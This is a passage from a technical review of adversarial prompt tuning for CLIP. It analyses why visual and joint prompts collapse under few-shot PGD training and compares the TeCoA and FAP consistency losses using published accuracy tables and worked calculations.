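The 6-point margin probably understates what weight tuning can do. Mao and colleagues tuned the weights for ten epochs against a two-step PGD attack at 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes a later recipe with ten PGD steps, two epochs and a different optimiser, AdamW. With that recipe, *Robust CLIP* beat the original weight-tuned encoder on ImageNet by 15.7 points of natural accuracy and 17.4 points of robust accuracy at 1/255. A better recipe might also help prompt tuning, but *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision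 Language Models* (2024) compared the two approaches and again found that prompt tuning gave limited robustness.

### The large prompt and the small baseline

The visual prompt that Mao and colleagues trained combines prompt tokens with a pixel border, and it comes in very different sizes. Zhou and colleagues describe the large version as having 200 tokens and a border 40 pixels wide. For their own few-shot experiments they took smaller settings from the published code, with five tokens at the input layer and a 30-pixel border. They call this baseline AdvVP. (The code's example command for ImageNet has yet another size, 100 tokens.)

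| | Large version | AdvVP baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt tokens | 200 | 5 |
| Border width (pixels) | 40 | 30 |
| Trained values in the tokens | 153,600 | 3,840 |
| Trained values in the border | 88,320 | 69,840 |
| Share of trained values in the tokens | 63% | 5% |

AdvVP is therefore mostly a pixel prompt. If every token in the first layer received equal attention, the large version's prompt tokens would get 80% of it and AdvVP's would get 9%. AdvVP's border covers almost all of the outer ring of patches, which contains 24 of the 49. A poor result for AdvVP is weak evidence of what token prompts can do, because 95% of its trained values are in pixel space, where the earlier experiments on CLIP also found little benefit.

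### Collapses with few examples

Zhou and colleagues trained AdvVP on the standard encoder with the TeCoA loss, separately on each of 11 datasets, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for 16 images per class, with attacks at 1/255.

| Dataset | Natural accuracy without prompt (%) | Natural accuracy with AdvVP (%) | Robust accuracy with AdvVP (%) |
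| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 | 91.50 | 90.40 ± 0.42 | 52.60 ± 1.14 |
| Flowers102 | 66.90 | 56.17 ± 0.61 | 22.03 ± 0.45 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.10 | 54.70 ± 0.64 | 17.63 ± 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 62.10 | 46.27 ± 1.46 | 12.77 ± 1.46 |
| OxfordPets | 87.40 | 56.40 ± 38.18 | 16.43 ± 11.55 |
| DTD | 43.70 | 29.20 ± 9.73 | 13.87 ± 4.00 |
| EuroSAT | 45.20 | 18.13 ± 5.96 | 15.83 ± 4.65 |
| StanfordCars | 60.40 | 14.83 ± 20.34 | 3.57 ± 4.69 |
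| FGVCAircraft | 19.20 | 1.33 ± 0.24 | 0.63 ± 0.39 |
| Food101 | 80.50 | 1.07 ± 0.09 | 0.80 ± 0.28 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 62.00 | 0.97 ± 0.21 | 0.93 ± 0.21 |

On the last three datasets, which have 100 or 101 classes, the prompted model does no better than random guessing. CLIP classified four out of five Food101 images correctly before prompt tuning and about one in a hundred afterwards.

The published means for OxfordPets and StanfordCars may not be close to the score of any single run. OxfordPets has a mean of 56.40 and a standard deviation of 38.18. If two of the three runs scored $a$ and the third scored $b$, the mean is $(2a+b)/3$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,|a-b|/3$, which gives $a \approx 83.4$ and $b \approx 2.4$. Guessing among 37 breeds would score 2.7%, so two runs seem to have worked and one to have collapsed. The same arithmetic for StanfordCars gives one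 run at about 44% and two at 0.5%, which is also the level of guessing.

Training on more images didn't fix this. On OxfordPets, the standard deviation is between 33 and 39 points at every training size from one to sixteen images per class. On Food101, the published figures are consistent with two successes in 15 runs, one with a single image per class and one with four. When Zhou and colleagues trained on only half of each dataset's classes, natural accuracy on those classes was 2.27% for Food101 and 1.77% for UCF101, about the same as random guessing.

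These failures pull down AdvVP's average over the 11 datasets, so another method may beat that average only because it avoided collapsing. On Caltech101, Flowers102 and SUN397, where AdvVP trained reliably, it raised robust accuracy by 16 to 26 points over CLIP without a prompt.

### Learning rate, depth and loss

AdvVP's learning rate is an obvious possible cause. Zhou and colleagues trained it with an initial rate of 40, about 11,000 times the 0.0035 they used for their joint prompts. In plain gradient descent at a rate of 40, a gradient of 0.001 would move a trained value by 0.04 in a single step. For a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, that is about ten times the attacker's budget of 1/255. Pixel prompts may need a high rate because each pixel has only a small effect on the loss, but a rate that suits the border could easily be too high for the tokens.

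The rate can't be the whole explanation, because AdvVP kept 90% natural accuracy on Caltech101 at the same rate. Caltech101 and Food101 each have about 1,600 training images at this setting, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference either. Mao and colleagues also use a rate of 40 in their example command for the full ImageNet training set.

A low learning rate does not prevent collapse either. Zhou and colleagues' baseline, AdvVLP, has two prompt tokens on the image side and two on the text side at each of nine layers, and is trained at a learning rate of 0.0035. With 16 images per class on Food101, it reached 43.30% natural accuracy with a standard deviation of 29.85, which is consistent with two runs at about 64% and one at 1%. With one image per class, all three runs were close to 1%. So a prompt can collapse without a high learning rate or shallow placement, although either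 might still make collapse more likely.

Shallow placement is a better explanation for AdvVP's limited robustness when training does succeed. On Flowers102, AdvVP reached 22.03% robust accuracy and AdvVLP 58.70%, both with little variation between runs. However, AdvVLP also trains text prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to depth alone. *Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) found deep prompts much harder to train in vision-language models than in ordinary image classifiers, and sensitive to the training settings. The paper attributes this to each layer's prompts learning independently and to their random starting values disturbing the encoder's output.

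AdvVP and AdvVLP both use the TeCoA loss, which is computed only on attacked images. When the standard encoder misclassifies nearly all of these, the prompt may be able to lower the loss fastest by making all images look alike. Giving 101 classes equal probability gives a loss of $\ln 101 \approx 4.6$, whereas an attack that leaves the correct class 0.06 behind another in cosine similarity gives a loss of about 6 at CLIP's usual temperature. The prompt would then lower the loss by discarding the information that distinguishes one dish from another, and could get stuck there.

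Zhou and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis. In a failed run on DTD, the loss stopped falling soon after training began. Training on the normal images before the attacked ones fixed the problem, as did a loss that included both. They attribute the failure to poor natural accuracy on the few-shot dataset. Low accuracy in the original CLIP can't be the whole explanation, because it scored 87.4% on OxfordPets but only 62.1% on SUN397, where AdvVP never collapsed at 16 images per class. The starting prompt may already have damaged the predictions on some datasets. The design can preserve the ability to recognise food, since an AdvVP prompt trained on 16 images per class from ImageNet scored 56.53% on Food101.

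Later work does little to confirm the collapses. The pixel prompt that Yang, Xia and colleagues trained did not collapse on OxfordPets or Food101, but it started from a robust encoder. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, use the same 11 datasets, but their main comparison covers only text prompts. *TAME* (2026) includes a visual-only design and finds it less flexible than separate visual and text prompts. But it measures transfer from ImageNet, where AdvVP was also stable. Zhou and colleagues report no AdvVP runs with a lower learning rate or with deeper tokens, so the separate effects of the two are unknown. Rerunning the OxfordPets and Food101 experiments with different learning rates for the border and the tokens would test this with little compute.

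## Joining the image and text prompts

A visual prompt changes how CLIP encodes an image, but CLIP still compares the result with embeddings of hand-written class sentences. Joint prompts change both the image and text embeddings. The three main designs insert the same number of vectors in the same places, but differ in whether they train the image and text prompts separately or compute one set from the other.

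### Three designs

All three designs use deep prompts in both encoders. Write $P^v_i$ for the new prompts inserted at layer $i$ of the image encoder, and $P^t_i$ for those inserted at layer $i$ of the text encoder. The designs set these prompts as follows:

- AdvVLP trains $P^v_i$ and $P^t_i$ independently.
- AdvMaPLe trains $P^t_i$ and computes the image prompts from them, $P^v_i = F_i(P^t_i)$.
- FAP (few-shot adversarial prompt learning) trains $P^v_i$ and computes the text prompts from them, $P^t_i = h(P^v_i)$.

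$F_i$ is a trained linear map from 512 numbers to 768, and $h$ is one from 768 to 512.

In *MaPLe*, Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) developed the text-to-image design for unattacked images. Zhou and colleagues trained it adversarially with the TeCoA loss. For their own method, FAP, they reversed the projection and replaced the loss with one that combines cross-entropy on the normal image with a penalty for predicting differently on the attacked one.

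All three use two prompt tokens per encoder in the first nine of its 12 layers, and start from the standard ViT-B/32. Training updates only the prompts and any projections. It runs for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.0035, against two-step PGD at 1/255. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses FAP's direction, token count and depth for the joint version of its method, but starts from a robust encoder.

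### What a projection changes

All three designs use the same prompts for every image, whereas some later designs recompute them for each one. After training, the projection can be applied once and discarded. Each design then has 18 prompt vectors per encoder, or 23,040 numbers in total, so at test time the three networks differ only in the values of their prompts.

A projection doesn't restrict the prompts' values either. If the 18 text vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors of 512 numbers practically always are, a linear map can send them to any 18 image vectors. The same holds for projecting image vectors to text vectors. Coupling can therefore produce any pair of prompts that independent training can, so its effect must come from how the prompts change during training.

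To see how the route differs, take one text vector $p^t$ and its image vector $p^v = F p^t$, leaving out the map's bias. Let $g_t$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to each. An ordinary gradient step at rate $\eta$ updates both $p^t$ and $F$, and to first order the two prompts move by

$$\Delta p^t = -\eta\,(g_t + F^{\top} g_v), \qquad \Delta p^v = -\eta\,(\|p^t\|^2 g_v + F F^{\top} g_v + F g_t)$$

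With independent prompts, the steps would be just $-\eta g_t$ and $-\eta g_v$. With coupling, each gradient affects both the text and image prompts. Reversing the projection swaps the roles of $p^t$ and $p^v$ in these formulas.

Khattak and colleagues wanted this mixing, which they expected to keep the two sides working together. They trained on half of each dataset's classes (the base classes) and tested on both halves, using unattacked images and ViT-B/16. These are averages over 11 datasets:

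| Design, unattacked images | Base classes (%) | New classes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 82.15 | 74.07 |
| Text-to-image, one map per layer | 82.28 | 75.14 |
| Text-to-image, one shared map | 82.29 | 74.34 |
| Image-to-text | 81.37 | 73.25 |

Text-to-image coupling adds about a point on new classes over independent prompts, though the independent prompts also covered 12 layers instead of nine, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of coupling. Most of the gain disappears when all the layers share one map. Using a separate map for each layer requires training 3.55 million values, compared with 0.41 million for a shared map.

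On unattacked images, the direction FAP uses performs worst of the four. Khattak and colleagues suggest that projecting from 768 numbers down to 512 loses information. That seems doubtful, because there are only 18 prompt vectors, which fit easily into 512 dimensions.

Under attack, the choice between independent and text-to-image prompts seems to matter very little unless a run collapses. With 16 images per class and the TeCoA loss, Zhou and colleagues measured average robust accuracies of 30.8% for AdvVLP and 33.0% for AdvMaPLe. Splitting up the average shows where the difference comes from:

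| Robust accuracy, PGD-100 at 1/255 | AdvVLP (%) | AdvMaPLe (%) | FAP (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroSAT | 17.3 | 33.0 | 39.7 |
| Food101 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| Mean of the other nine datasets | 33.9 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Mean of all 11 | 30.8 | 33.0 | 34.6 |

AdvVLP's Food101 result includes the apparently collapsed run discussed earlier, and its natural accuracy on EuroSAT was 15.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. On the other nine datasets, the two designs perform about equally. FAP scores about one percentage point higher on those nine, but it changes the loss as well as the projection.

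*TAME* compared the same designs after training on ImageNet and testing on all 11 datasets, but the results give no consistent ranking. Under PGD with ViT-B/16, text-to-image prompts averaged 22.0%, independent prompts 22.7% and FAP 22.1%. With ViT-B/32, the averages were 21.1%, 20.8% and 23.6%. FAP's advantage on ViT-B/32 was much larger under AutoAttack, where it scored 18.9% and both alternatives scored 11.0%. On ViT-B/16, however, independent prompts scored highest under AutoAttack at 17.2%, followed by FAP at 16.2% and text-to-image prompts at 15.6%.

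### How text-to-image prompts collapse

Zhou and colleagues reversed the usual text-to-image projection because it became unstable under their new loss. When they trained both directions with different values of $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty for inconsistent predictions, the text-to-image version lost a lot of accuracy at some moderate values.

In the loss curves of an unstable run, the penalty dropped to zero early in training and stayed near zero through the middle, while the loss on normal images remained high. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the text prompts had converged to a trivial solution in which CLIP makes the same predictions for normal and attacked images.

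A text prompt can do this by drowning out the class name. If every class sentence ends up with the same embedding $z^t$, then any image with embedding $z$ has the same similarity to all $K$ classes, and

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z, z^t)/\tau)}{K \exp(\cos(z, z^t)/\tau)} = \frac{1}{K}$$

An attacker can move $z$ anywhere without changing the prediction, so the consistency penalty is zero. But the classifier gives all $K$ classes equal probability, so its cross-entropy on normal images is $\ln K$, or about 3.85 for DTD's 47 textures.

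This solution can have a lower total loss than a working prompt. Suppose a working prompt for DTD has a natural loss of 1.5 and a penalty of 1.0. With $\lambda = 1$ its total loss is 2.5, well below the 3.85 from guessing. With $\lambda = 3$ its total is 4.5, which is worse than guessing. By this simple calculation, collapse should become more likely as $\lambda$ grows, but Zhou and colleagues saw the worst results at moderate values, so the starting point and the path of training must matter too.

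Zhou and colleagues' plots for DTD, OxfordPets and Caltech101 show that the severity of the damage and the harmful values of $\lambda$ also depend on the dataset. They describe the loss of accuracy on OxfordPets, which requires telling similar breeds apart, as unacceptable. The drop was slight on Caltech101, which contains everyday objects.

They explain the fix by saying that a text prompt computed from an image prompt is less adaptable, so it can't drive the penalty to zero. One reason to doubt this is that $h$ is itself trained, so the text prompts can still reach the same values as before, including the trivial solution. The projection may slow their training or change the path it takes.

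The other reason is that independent prompts work well with FAP's loss even though they leave the text side completely free. In a separate experiment with three random seeds, AdvVLP trained this way reached 39.04% robust accuracy on base classes, with a standard deviation of only 1.42 points averaged over the datasets. If free text prompts were enough to cause the collapse, this design should have collapsed too. The cause may instead be the term $F g_t$ in the formula above, which lets a text prompt moving toward the trivial solution pull the image prompts with it. The published plots cover only the two coupled designs, so running independent prompts over the same range of $\lambda$ would help settle this.

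The reversed projection does not prevent every failure either. With four images per class on OxfordPets, FAP's natural accuracy was 42.10%, with a standard deviation of 29.52 points. With one image per class on Flowers102, it was 10.40%, compared with 66.90% for CLIP without a trained prompt. These failures did not occur at 16 images per class, where the standard deviation of natural accuracy was at most 1.14 points on any dataset.

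### Separating the projection from the loss

FAP differs from AdvMaPLe in two ways, and Zhou and colleagues tested each change alone. They trained on the base classes with 16 images per class and averaged the results over 11 datasets.

| Projection | Loss | Base natural (%) | Base robust (%) | New natural (%) | New robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-to-image (AdvMaPLe) | TeCoA | 58.01 | 30.66 | 43.06 | 18.68 |
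| Image-to-text | TeCoA | 57.96 | 30.10 | 43.73 | 19.01 |
| Text-to-image | FAP's | 64.81 | 35.26 | 45.01 | 20.25 |
| Image-to-text (FAP) | FAP's | 70.60 | 39.15 | 51.79 | 23.65 |

Reversing the projection from text-to-image to image-to-text has almost no effect under the TeCoA loss, but under the new loss it raises robust accuracy on base classes by 3.9 points. The new loss itself adds 4.6 points with text-to-image prompts and 9.1 with image-to-text prompts. The gain is smaller with text-to-image prompts because the new loss creates more instability in that design.

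This also fits the finding that reversing the projection has no effect under TeCoA, whose loss has no consistency penalty that a trivial solution could cancel. TeCoA fails in a different way, described earlier, which the reversal doesn't fix.

The further 3.9 points could come from very few datasets. In the main experiments, FAP's accuracy on DTD's base classes is 69.17% natural and 41.63% robust. If the text-to-image version fell to chance accuracy, about 4%, on DTD alone, the 11-dataset averages would drop by 5.9 points (natural) and 3.4 points (robust), close to the observed gaps of 5.8 and 3.9. Zhou and colleagues publish only averages for the text-to-image version, so this can't be checked, but they also attribute the gain to fixing instabilities on certain datasets.

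The ablation also gives no spread for any row, so some of the differences may be due to random variation. In the main experiments, AdvMaPLe's robust accuracy on base classes has a published standard deviation of 4.71 points, but this is the mean of the 11 datasets' standard deviations. If the datasets vary independently, the average accuracy across them has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The 0.6-point drop from reversing the projection under TeCoA is well below this, and even the 4.6-point gain from the loss is less than twice this. The ablation also appears to use only $\lambda = 1.5$, since its last row is identical to the result for that value in a separate test of $\lambda$. The text-to-image design might do better at another value.

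The strongest evidence that the loss matters more than the structure comes from the independent prompts. This table compares AdvVLP under both losses with FAP, using the three-seed averages:

| Prompts and loss | Base natural (%) | Base robust (%) | New natural (%) | New robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, TeCoA | 58.95 | 32.37 | 46.92 | 21.61 |
| Independent, FAP's loss | 70.06 | 39.04 | 48.95 | 22.48 |
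| Image-to-text, FAP's loss | 70.52 | 38.05 | 49.58 | 21.86 |

With the same loss, independent prompts have higher robust accuracy than FAP, by about a point on base classes and 0.6 points on new ones, while FAP's natural accuracy is about half a point higher. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. FAP's projection therefore repairs a fault of text-to-image coupling, but there is no sign that it works better than no projection. Independent prompts also have about an eighteenth as many trained parameters.

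### Depth and length

Zhou and colleagues also varied how many layers receive prompts (depth) and how many tokens each layer receives (length), with 16 images per class.

| Layers or tokens | Robust, varying depth (%) | Robust, varying length (%) | Natural, varying depth (%) | Natural, varying length (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 19.0 | 56.9 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 41.5 | 59.2 | 75.5 | 85.3 |
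| 6 | 49.5 | 61.1 | 77.5 | 84.4 |
| 8 | 52.8 | 60.0 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| 10 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| 12 | 57.3 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

The caption gives the dataset as StanfordCars, which is almost certainly a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, FAP scores 54.23% natural and 19.23% robust accuracy on StanfordCars with 16 images per class, whereas every natural accuracy in this ablation is above 71%. The closest match among the 11 datasets is Flowers102, where FAP scores 86.27% and 61.47%. However, the two-token run, which should be the standard setup, scores 3.7 points lower than that on natural accuracy and 4.6 points lower on robust accuracy. The trends are still informative, but they come from a single dataset, and it's unclear which one.

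Increasing prompt depth from two layers to 12 triples robust accuracy, from 19.0% to 57.3%, and raises natural accuracy by 12.4 points. Most of the robust gain comes by layer six, and layers beyond the tenth add nothing. Longer prompts help much less, but the length test presumably started from nine layers, which already gave most of the benefit of depth. A fairer comparison uses similar starting points. Going from eight layers to 12 at the standard length adds eight tokens per side and raises robust accuracy by 4.5 points, while going from two tokens per layer to six at nine layers adds 36 tokens per side and raises it by 4.2 points. Extra tokens therefore seem to help more in new layers than in layers that already have some.

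This would be expected if attacks disturb features throughout the encoder, because a deep prompt can act on the disturbance at several stages. It also supports the earlier suspicion that AdvVP's shallow tokens limited its robustness. However, these runs vary the prompt depth in both the image and text encoders at once, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the image encoder.

Deeper and longer prompts may not help on unfamiliar classes. On unattacked images, Khattak and colleagues found that prompting nine layers worked best, and that longer prompts lowered accuracy on new classes while accuracy on base classes stayed about the same. When Zhou and colleagues extended FAP to 12 layers and doubled its ImageNet training images to 32 per class, average robust accuracy on other datasets rose only from 25.06% to 25.39%.

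## Training losses: from attacked labels to cross-modal consistency

FAP's loss helped joint prompts much more than FAP's projection did. The TeCoA loss trains CLIP to label the attacked image correctly, whereas FAP's loss trains it to label the normal image correctly and to make nearly the same prediction for the attacked one. FAP's loss also pushes the embeddings of the two images apart.

### Cross-entropy on attacked images

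Write $\tilde z$ for the embedding of the attacked image and $\tilde p$ for CLIP's predicted probabilities. The TeCoA loss, from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \tilde p_y, \qquad \tilde p_i = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(\tilde z, z^{t_i})/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(\tilde z, z^{t_j})/\tau\right)}$$

The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) describes this loss as pulling the attacked image's embedding towards the correct text embedding and pushing it away from the incorrect ones. The derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is $\tilde p_i$ for a wrong class $i$ and $\tilde p_y - 1$ for the correct class $y$, so the push away from a wrong class is proportional to the probability CLIP assigns it. If CLIP assigns an attacked cat image a probability of 0.5 for dog and 0.1 for truck, training lowers the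 dog score five times as strongly as the truck score.

The TeCoA loss uses only attacked images, but a prompt with a low loss against a perfect attacker would also classify normal images well. This is because the attacker can leave an image unchanged, so the loss under the worst perturbation is at least as high as the loss on the normal image. Such a prompt is hard to reach from a standard encoder, which misclassifies nearly every attacked image at the start of training.

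This probably happened in the stalled DTD runs described earlier, which Zhou and colleagues fixed by first tuning the prompt on normal images. Those runs used eight images per class. AdvMaPLe's natural accuracy at that setting was 33.20% with a standard deviation of 19.91 points, consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 5%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the failures happen when a dataset differs a lot from CLIP's pre-training data, because the prompt has to learn the task and robustness together from a few attacked images. The clearest case is EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset with ten classes. With eight training images per class, FAP scored 76.57% on normal images, while AdvVLP scored 10.87%, about the same as guessing, with a standard deviation of only 0.71 points.

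A loss that includes the normal images also avoided the stalled runs on DTD, but only with enough data. With eight images per class, FAP's natural accuracy on DTD was 52.13% and varied little across runs. With four, it was 31.27% with a standard deviation of 17.60 points, which suggests that one of the three runs failed. With two images per class, two runs probably failed.

### Natural error and boundary error

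The idea behind FAP's loss comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who developed a training method called TRADES for ordinary image classifiers. They start from the fact that a classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways. Either it already gets the normal image wrong, or it gets the normal image right and the attacker can flip the answer. The robust error is therefore a sum:

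$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. The undefended CLIP in the earlier table has a natural error of 38.1% and a boundary error of 57.7%.

Reducing natural error can increase robust error, and vice versa. In a toy example, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive in intervals of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the intervals exactly makes no natural errors. But every input is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker can flip every answer and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half of the inputs, but the attacker can't change any of its answers, so its robust error is also 50%.

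TRADES replaces the two kinds of error with two losses that a network can be trained on. One is the usual cross-entropy on the normal image. The other measures how much an attacker can change the prediction, without reference to the true label. A weight on the second loss sets the balance. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of about 8/255, the results under a 20-step PGD attack were:

| Weight on disagreement | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
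| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

The first increases in the weight add most of the robustness, while natural accuracy keeps falling as the weight grows. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% natural and 56.61% robust accuracy. Standard adversarial training, which uses only attacked images, reached 87.30% and 47.04% with the same architecture.

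### The CLIP version

For CLIP, Zhou and colleagues compare the two predictions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With $p$ for the prediction on the normal image, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{\tilde p_i}$$

FAP multiplies the KL divergence by one more factor, which depends on the image embeddings alone:

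$$L_{\text{FAP}} = -\log p_y + \lambda\left(\cos(z, \tilde z) + 1\right) \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{\tilde p_i}$$

The factor is 2 if the normal and attacked embeddings point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions, so training can lower the loss either by making the predictions agree or by moving the embeddings apart.

Suppose that there are three classes and the first is correct. CLIP's prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the normal image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for the attacked one. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the losses are as follows (the totals use unrounded values):

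| Loss | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | $-\ln 0.4$ | 0.916 |
| Natural cross-entropy | $-\ln 0.7$ | 0.357 |
| KL divergence | $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}$ | 0.208 |
| Natural plus KL, no extra factor | $0.357 + 1.5 \times 0.208$ | 0.669 |
| FAP, embeddings with cosine 0.9 | $0.357 + 1.5 \times 1.9 \times 0.208$ | 0.951 |
| FAP, embeddings with cosine 0.2 | $0.357 + 1.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.208$ | 0.732 |

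The last two rows have identical predictions, so the attacker does equally well in both. FAP's loss is lower in the final row only because the embeddings are further apart.

The KL divergence doesn't depend on the correct class. Suppose CLIP predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for both the clean and the adversarial image, and the correct class is one of those with probability 0.1. The divergence is zero, although both predictions are wrong. The natural cross-entropy is -ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303, and it is the only part of the loss that pushes CLIP towards the correct class.

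The KL term also gives the attacked image an easier target than TeCoA does. In the worked example, TeCoA's gradient with respect to the attacked image's three scores is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1), which moves the prediction towards a probability of 1 for the first class. The KL gradient is (−0.3, 0.3, 0), which only moves it towards the (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) that CLIP already predicts for the normal image. When CLIP's prediction for the normal image is uncertain, the KL term doesn't force the prediction for the attacked image to be certain. This may be why the two-term loss is easier to train from a standard encoder.

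Yang and colleagues use the same two terms but swap the predictions in the KL divergence, which changes it from 0.208 to 0.234 in the example. They set $\lambda$ to 100, while FAP uses 1.5. These weights are hard to compare because Yang and colleagues start from a robust encoder that already keeps the disagreement small, and because the scale of $\lambda$ depends on whether the code sums or averages the divergence over the classes.

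### Comparing the losses

Zhou and colleagues tested seven losses with FAP's image-to-text prompts, training on 16 images per base class and averaging the results over 11 datasets. In the table, JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. Mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) are alternatives to the cosine for separating the embeddings. The "flipped" column is natural accuracy minus robust accuracy, which estimates the boundary error.

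| Loss | Base natural (%) | Base robust (%) | Flipped by the attack (%) | New natural (%) | New robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 57.96 | 30.10 | 27.9 | 43.73 | 19.01 |
| Natural + TeCoA | 48.18 | 26.57 | 21.6 | 36.52 | 16.41 |
| Natural + JS | 74.02 | 34.38 | 39.6 | 56.91 | 20.75 |
| Natural + KL | 71.20 | 37.70 | 33.5 | 49.52 | 21.18 |
| Natural + KL with MSE | 77.73 | 20.34 | 57.4 | 64.73 | 15.90 |
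| Natural + KL with MAE | 74.02 | 30.56 | 43.5 | 57.41 | 17.59 |
| Natural + KL with cosine (FAP) | 70.60 | 39.15 | 31.5 | 51.79 | 23.65 |

Replacing TeCoA with natural cross-entropy and KL raises robust accuracy on base classes by 7.6 points, even though the attack flips more images (33.5%, up from 27.9%). Robust accuracy improves because natural accuracy rises by 13 points, while about the same share of correct answers remain correct under attack (53%, compared with 52% for TeCoA). The new loss explicitly penalizes disagreement, but its main benefit over TeCoA is that CLIP classifies more unattacked images correctly.

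Adding the natural cross-entropy to TeCoA makes every result worse, which would be surprising if TeCoA's only problem were the lack of normal images. A few more failed runs could explain the drop, since one dataset falling from 70% to chance lowers an 11-dataset average by about six points. Even so, the result suggests that a natural term doesn't reliably prevent collapse when the attacked images still have to match one-hot labels.

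The JS result probably reflects the weight more than the choice of divergence. When two predictions are close, JS is about a quarter of KL (0.054 and 0.208 in the worked example). If the ablation kept $\lambda$ at 1.5 throughout, the JS version penalised disagreement about as much as KL would with a weight near 0.4, which could explain its higher natural accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

### Where the improvement comes from

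The new loss has a similar effect on independent joint prompts. In the earlier comparison of AdvVLP under both losses, it added 6.7 points of robust accuracy on base classes but only 0.9 on new ones. When Zhou and colleagues instead trained the prompts on ImageNet and attacked them on all 11 datasets, the new loss improved robust accuracy on ten.

The variation between runs also fell sharply. The standard deviation on base classes, averaged over the datasets, went from 11.67 to 1.30 points for natural accuracy and from 6.67 to 1.42 for robust accuracy. This suggests that much of the gain comes from avoiding failed runs. The results for prompts trained on all the classes, with 16 images each, support this:

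| Dataset | Natural accuracy, AdvVLP with TeCoA (%) | Natural accuracy, FAP (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 53.23 | 52.53 |
| Caltech101 | 92.37 | 91.10 |
| OxfordPets | 82.93 | 81.90 |
| DTD | 57.53 | 55.17 |
| FGVCAircraft | 23.27 | 23.50 |
| EuroSAT | 15.50 | 81.70 |
| Average of all 11 | 58.62 | 65.32 |

EuroSAT accounts for 6.0 points of the 6.7-point gap between the two averages. On the other five datasets in the table, where TeCoA trained reliably, FAP is slightly behind on four and slightly ahead on one. FAP also couples its prompts, but coupling made little difference when both designs used the same loss. So with a standard encoder and an unusual dataset, the two-term loss can determine whether training works, but on a dataset of everyday objects it may not improve natural accuracy.

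### The weight on consistency

Zhou and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ in FAP's loss, again training on the base classes:

| $\lambda$ | Base robust (%) | New robust (%) | Base natural (%) | New natural (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 36.31 | 22.34 | 71.95 | 52.47 |
| 1.5 | 39.15 | 23.65 | 70.60 | 51.79 |
| 2.0 | 40.36 | 23.73 | 68.46 | 46.99 |
| 2.5 | 41.38 | 23.90 | 68.44 | 48.49 |
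| 3.0 | 40.58 | 22.84 | 67.15 | 46.15 |
| 3.5 | 39.04 | 20.64 | 66.49 | 41.57 |

Robust accuracy peaks at 2.5 on both base and new classes. Raising the setting from the default of 1.5 to 2.5 increases robust accuracy on base classes by 2.2 points and lowers natural accuracy by the same amount. On new classes, robust accuracy barely improves and natural accuracy falls by 3.3 points, so 1.5 is a reasonable default for prompts that have to handle unfamiliar classes. These figures give no reason to go above 2.5, since at 3.5 base robust accuracy is the same as at 1.5 and natural accuracy is four points lower.

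The worked example shows how the penalty can reduce natural accuracy. KL falls when either prediction moves towards the other, so training can reduce it by making the normal prediction more like the attacked one. For the normal image's score in the correct class, the gradient of the natural cross-entropy is −0.30 and that of the KL term is +0.25, so under gradient descent the cross-entropy raises the score and the KL term lowers it. In the version without the cosine factor, the KL term outweighs the cross-entropy once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.2, and training then makes CLIP less confident in a correct answer.

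This doesn't explain why robust accuracy eventually falls too. In the TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was still rising slowly at a weight of 5. A prompt has far fewer trained values than a full network, so beyond some point, tuning it may be unable to make predictions more stable without also making them less accurate. A large $\lambda$ also favours the trivial solution described earlier, in which CLIP gives every class the same probability.

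### Does it help to push the embeddings apart?

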